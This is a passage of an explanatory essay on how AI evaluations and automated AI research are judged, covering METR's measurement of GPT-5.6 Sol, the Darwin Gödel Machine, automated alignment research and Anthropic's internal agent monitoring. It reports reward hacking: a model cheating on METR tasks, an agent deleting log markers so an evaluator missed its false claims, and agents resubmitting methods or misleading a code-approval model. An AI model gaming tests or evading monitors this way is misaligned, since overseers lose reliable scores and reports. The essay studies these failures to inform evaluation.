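The three rules can give very different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the six attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third.

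The middle figure is the least certain of the three, though it may look like a fair compromise. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The model may also cheat mainly on tasks that are difficult for it, in which case the remaining attempts would make it look better than it is.

Of the other two figures, the one that counts cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, which matters to a customer who wants usable work. It may understate what the model could do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The figure that counts cheating as success measures how often the model got the evaluator to accept its work by any means. This is of some interest to anyone worried about models evading controls, but most real work, unlike a test, has no hidden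 answer to extract.

The choice also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A reader who saw only one figure could misjudge how much the result depended on the rule.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. All of them depend on detecting the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. Publishing the rival figures made clear that METR's conclusion had to rest on other evidence. Using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

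### Agreeing on how to decide

People who cannot agree on a criterion may still agree on a fair way to choose one. A simple safeguard is to fix the criteria before anyone sees the results, as companies do when they choose the main measure for an experiment on customers. Otherwise, a manager who knows that version A wins only if speed gets at least 43% of the weight can easily come to believe that speed deserves 45%. If everyone writes down their weights and the endpoints of each scale before the search begins, nobody can adjust them to suit the version they prefer.

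Medicine provides evidence that it matters whether researchers choose their criteria before seeing the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Among those published later, when researchers had to register that outcome publicly in advance, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because other things also changed over those decades and new treatments may have had less room to improve on old ones. But the fall is large enough to suggest that some earlier researchers chose their main outcome after seeing the data.

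A criterion fixed early can still be a poor one. Gallie's point about changing circumstances applies here, because a search may find a kind of program that nobody had in mind when they set the weights. If that happens, the firm should be free to change its criteria, as long as it also reports the result under the old ones.

Adversarial collaboration goes further by having people who disagree design and analyse a study together, often with a neutral colleague. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness stops rising with income above a certain level. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they reported that happiness does level off, but only among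 the least happy people. Most people had given the most cheerful answer to Kahneman's yes-or-no questions, so his score could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, which was a narrower definition of happiness than he had realised.

This worked because both men wanted to know the same thing and accepted the same data as evidence. Developers who disagree about the maintainability of versions A and B could similarly agree on ten changes for newcomers to make, write down how long they expect each change to take, and accept the measured times as evidence. The two sides in the chip-layout dispute have never run such a joint test. Testing together could show the developers that B's maintainability score should be 0.6 instead of 0.7, but it would not settle how much weight maintainability should get.

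An independent evaluator can help when the parties don't trust each other's figures. For example, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning, and METR published an unflattering account of the model's cheating instead of a single impressive number. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator's independence therefore depends on who controls access and publication as well as who does the testing.

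Deliberation, unlike these methods, involves asking the people affected what they want, after giving them information and time to discuss it. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies invited random samples of their customers to spend a weekend discussing how to meet future demand. No formula could settle how to weigh cost against pollution and reliability, so the customers had to judge for themselves. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average, and that the results helped bring about new wind projects in the state.

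The customers evidently did not have fixed weights that a survey could have collected. Deliberation is therefore more useful than a quick vote when people have not thought much about a question, but it also gives influence to whoever writes the briefing papers and picks the experts. A weekend of discussion is too slow for judging each candidate in a search, so deliberation has to produce a rule that an evaluator can apply.

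### Who takes part

One objection to all these procedures is that people who disagree about the criteria will also disagree about who should set them. Arrow's theorem doesn't address that dispute, because it takes the voters as given. Wallach and colleagues raise the same problem for human judges. To find demeaning language in a model's output, researchers could ask experts in linguistics, members of the groups concerned or cheap online workers, and each would bring different knowledge. In Texas, the companies consulted their own customers, but smoke from power stations also affects people elsewhere.

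A change in membership can reverse a vote, just as it reversed the verdict of the jury of managers and auditors. If five people weight speed at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, version A beats B by three votes to two. If two maintainers with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 join them, B wins by four votes to three.

The objection is strongest when everyone already knows how each person will vote, because arguing about whether to invite the maintainers is then just another way of arguing about A and B. It is weaker if the firm decides who votes before the search has produced any versions. At that stage, a manager may accept that people who maintain a program should have a say in it, without knowing which version they will prefer. The firm can also count the votes with and without the disputed members. If A wins both counts, the firm can install it without settling who should vote. If the winner changes,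 the firm should say so when it announces the result, because the people it left out will probably notice.

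## How are the results of automated AI research judged?

AI companies now use AI agents in their own research to write training code, run experiments and look for better ways to build the next model. Better models could speed up this research and so lead to still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. People disagree about how far this has gone, and the answer depends heavily on the measure. AI agents beat people by a wide margin at making a training program run faster, and they do well at research with a fixed target. But experts rejected both papers an agent wrote on open-ended research questions, and it is still unclear how much faster a whole laboratory now works.

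### A program that trains 52 times as fast

Anthropic gives each of its new models the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

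All the models start from the same code, so their scores can be compared fairly, but the figure of 52 means less by itself. Anthropic warns in a footnote that it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. If an engineer had already made the starting code four times as fast, the same final program would score 13 instead of 52, although Claude would be no less capable. Companies have already spent years optimizing the code they use to train their large models. When AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini, the whole training run became 1% shorter.

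### An agent that rewrites its own code

Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It applies the loop to the program that does the improving. Each candidate is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and controls how it works. An agent edits its own code to produce a child, and the evaluator tests the child on programming tasks. The system keeps a branching archive of agents and picks later parents from it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that some parts of the search process stay unchanged. The underlying language model also stays the same.

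The first agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks, and the best later agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some wrong patches pass SWE-bench's tests, but probably too few to explain a 30-point rise.

The developers wanted an agent that is better at improving itself, and they used coding scores as a proxy. They reasoned that an agent changes itself by writing code, so a better coder should also be better at improving itself. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version improved less. This result supports their reasoning, but it doesn't show that the gains would continue for long or extend to research tasks other than programming.

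The developers also caught an agent cheating. In a side experiment, they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their evaluator looked for these claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score because the evaluator could no longer detect the false claims. This is ordinary reward hacking, but an agent that can rewrite its own code has more ways to do it than one that only submits a kernel.

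### Research with a fixed target

Sometimes researchers can define a score even though nobody knows which method will raise it. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score's floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and its ceiling was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

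Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, a serious limitation for a method meant to supervise strong models.

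*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten ways a model can misbehave, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests. In this work, done largely at Anthropic, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

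For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not win by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

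To guard against methods that made the model less capable, Chen and colleagues tested knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the untrained model's interval. This rule is lenient. On a test with 500 questions and an original score of 70%, each interval would extend about four points in either direction, so a model could lose nearly eight points and still pass.

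The results held up well on tests the agents could not see. For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised only one did not produce methods that generalised.

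### Twenty-eight researchers and 150 attempts

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures, then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

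Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents could try something, read the score and try again. On some failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which may reflect the difficulty of getting a training method right the first time as much as the quality of the ideas. On the four failures where at least one human idea did both, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

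The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. There were only about four human ideas per failure, and Chen and colleagues trained each three times, so with the same error the best human score would be about one point too high. The two-point error is invented, but the bias always favours the side with more attempts. The held-out benchmark shows that the agents' gains over an untrained model were real, but the size of their lead over the researchers is less certain.

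A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and both sets reached similar scores. This suggests only that a particular researcher's starting idea added little on problems that already had published research and a way to score results. It doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas altogether, because they had read the same survey of human research in both sets of runs.

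A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the model that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues removed the flagged methods, but Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the inspection and may have missed some cheating.

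In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that model's Petri score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. But Petri was the target of the search in this test, so it was not an independent check. The score also covered only the ten failures, while the released model's training had to address many others.

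The method needs a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues expect that rare or new failures may not have one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that when researchers automate safety work that is hard to check, the output could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent sabotages the research. Without a low benchmark score to show them that they had failed, the developers would then trust a model that they should not.

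### Two papers that their judges had already written

Much research has no score to optimize, so someone has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an approach. To test whether agents can make these decisions, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, which it could not answer by looking online, and asked an original author to grade the result like a conference submission.

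One question was how well people can control "personas", the characters a language model can take on. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, an AI model for tables, no longer resemble the data it was prepared for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and a separate GPU budget.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
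| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agent did the engineering almost without help. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed GPU servers and produced complete papers, and the only technical fault it could not fix was in the software that ran it. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix.

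The authors objected that the agent had tested its ideas on small datasets that it had picked by hand or made up, and had then drawn conclusions that were too broad. On the TabPFN question, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both authors also found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered.

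The agent's first ideas were good, and both authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agent dropped its more ambitious ideas after weak tests and never returned to them. It planned 42 hours of exploration for the personas question but settled on a method after five. When it asked other AI systems to review its drafts, they raised many of the problems the authors later raised, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It finished both papers with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

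Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agent reported its negative results honestly, perhaps because it had no score to increase. The researchers then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case the first agent's software had caused its problems. The new agent improved on the first by using real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made no novel contribution either.

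### How far to trust the rejections

The two authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agreement between the authors and the AI reviewers is weak evidence against prejudice. The agent's own reviewer rejected every draft it saw, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

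Blind peer review avoids this bias, and AI-written papers have done better under it. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted by the main ACL conference that year, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

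These acceptances are not strong evidence of reliable research. Conference reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper and may not be experts on its subject. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on half of those, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements in total. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

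Blind reviewers can show whether an AI-written paper passes for an acceptable one, while the original authors can show whether it made progress on a question they know well. Having both judge the same papers would help. The verdicts could also differ because AI Scientist-v2 only had to write something good enough for a workshop, while Kirgis and colleagues' agent had to answer somebody else's question to the standard of a leading conference.

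Anthropic reports more encouraging figures for open-ended work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the company's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic calls a problem open-ended if it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one example, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Nobody knew the cause in advance, but everyone could tell when the crashes stopped, a clear sign of success that the personas question lacked. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, so the usual doubts about LLM judges apply to the 76% figure.

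Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

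Choosing 129 moments when the researcher went wrong favours the model. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview scored 20% on this second set, it would have won about 42% of all 256 comparisons, but that figure also depends on the mix of moments. The rise in scores between models on the same 129 moments is better evidence that models are improving than either percentage is that they outperform people.

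### The pace of a whole laboratory

Agents might speed up AI development a great deal even if they can't do open-ended research. Anthropic argues that brilliant new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of AI development depends on the kind of research they tested. To know whether Anthropic is progressing faster, an observer has to look at the whole company, and Anthropic's own figures give very different impressions.

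| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of the small training program | About 52 times the starting speed (April 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) |
| Research staff's median estimate of their output | About 4 times their output without AI (March 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) |
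| Pace of improvement in its models | No sustained doubling attributable to AI (September 2026) |

Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the true gain in output to be somewhat lower than its staff estimated. METR was more sceptical. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about an Anthropic risk report from February, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. The review also criticises the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

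The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Anthropic's models read internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at AL4 was under 1% in February. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

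In the same month it published the index, Anthropic reported in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in model improvement attributable to AI. This finding is compatible with the index, which measures who does the work rather than how fast the models improve.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the index counted working hours, with 26% led by Claude, 64% done jointly and 10% done mostly by people. If Claude made the first kind of work four times as fast and the second kind 1.5 times as fast, 100 hours of work would take

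26/4 + 64/1.5 + 10 ≈ 59 hours,

an overall speed-up of 1.7. If joint work became three times as fast, the total would fall to about 38 hours, a speed-up of 2.6. The same index is therefore compatible with more than a doubling and with less. The slowest part of the work sets a limit, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. The company also has more ideas than it can pursue. Research needs computing power as well as labour, and an agent that plans experiments twice as fast still has to wait for a chip to run them.

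*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company combined many benchmarks into one capability score per model. It then checked whether the scores rose more steeply from one model to the next. This measure lags behind current research because a model released in September reflects months of earlier work, and Claude led almost none of that work in February.

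A recent acceleration would also be hard to detect. Epoch AI finds that the industry's best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If the pace doubled today, the best score would be only about 2.3 points above the old trend after two months. The 90% interval for a single model's score can be wider than that, as it is for OpenAI's o1 (140.9 to 143.7).

A steeper line wouldn't show what caused it either. Epoch AI gives a rate of only 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, so the arrival of reasoning models more than doubled the pace. That speedup came from a new way to train models, so it isn't evidence that AI had taken over the research. A straight line also doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing, because if each point is harder to gain than the last, AI assistance could be helping to keep the line straight.

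METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Globaia, an educational website, summarises the result as about twice the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. This is compatible with the September finding, because METR looked at a later period and a doubling in late summer may not be sustained. The result is also limited to well-specified tasks, on which agents do best, so a company could advance twice as fast on everything it can score and much more slowly on the rest.

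### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI judged its progress by a milestone instead of a rate. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Fortune (2026) called the account unusually detailed and quoted OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

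OpenAI's definition leaves room for disagreement about what it means to do a task. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Those tasks count as successes for an intern, who works under direction, but not for an independent researcher. METR faced the same kind of choice and published three time horizons for one model, depending on how it counted cheating. OpenAI set the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result, so outsiders can learn what it claims but can't check how narrowly the system met the definition.

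The milestone also doesn't show whether progress can sustain itself, because a system can qualify as an intern either way. Whether it can depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Suppose a 10% better model speeds up research enough to yield another 5%, which yields another 2.5%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to 20%. If each step brought at least as much as the one before, the growth would not fade.

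Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Cunningham and colleagues on the economics of this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "broad" AI abilities from "narrow" ones, consider what would follow if AI sped up only the narrow ones, and call for more data on AI's weaknesses compared with human researchers. An estimate of the feedback from tasks like Anthropic's training program would probably be too high for research as a whole, because it leaves out choosing problems and judging results. The two rejected papers suggest that this part of research still depends on people, but two papers are too few to estimate how much.

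### Faster at what?

People who agree on the pace of automated AI research can still disagree about whether it is an improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated, and cannot show whether automation helps safety research as much as capabilities. The paper proposes tracking other measures as well, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether people can still oversee the work as it speeds up.

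Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the billion or more decisions it examined that month, or about one in 47,000. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything they shouldn't, or that the monitor misses most such attempts. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people look at around 50 of them.

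In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, but the share was about 12% for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers these figures conservative, because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Someone who wants safer models may find 12% encouraging because it is twice the overall share, or alarming because it leaves 88% for everything else.
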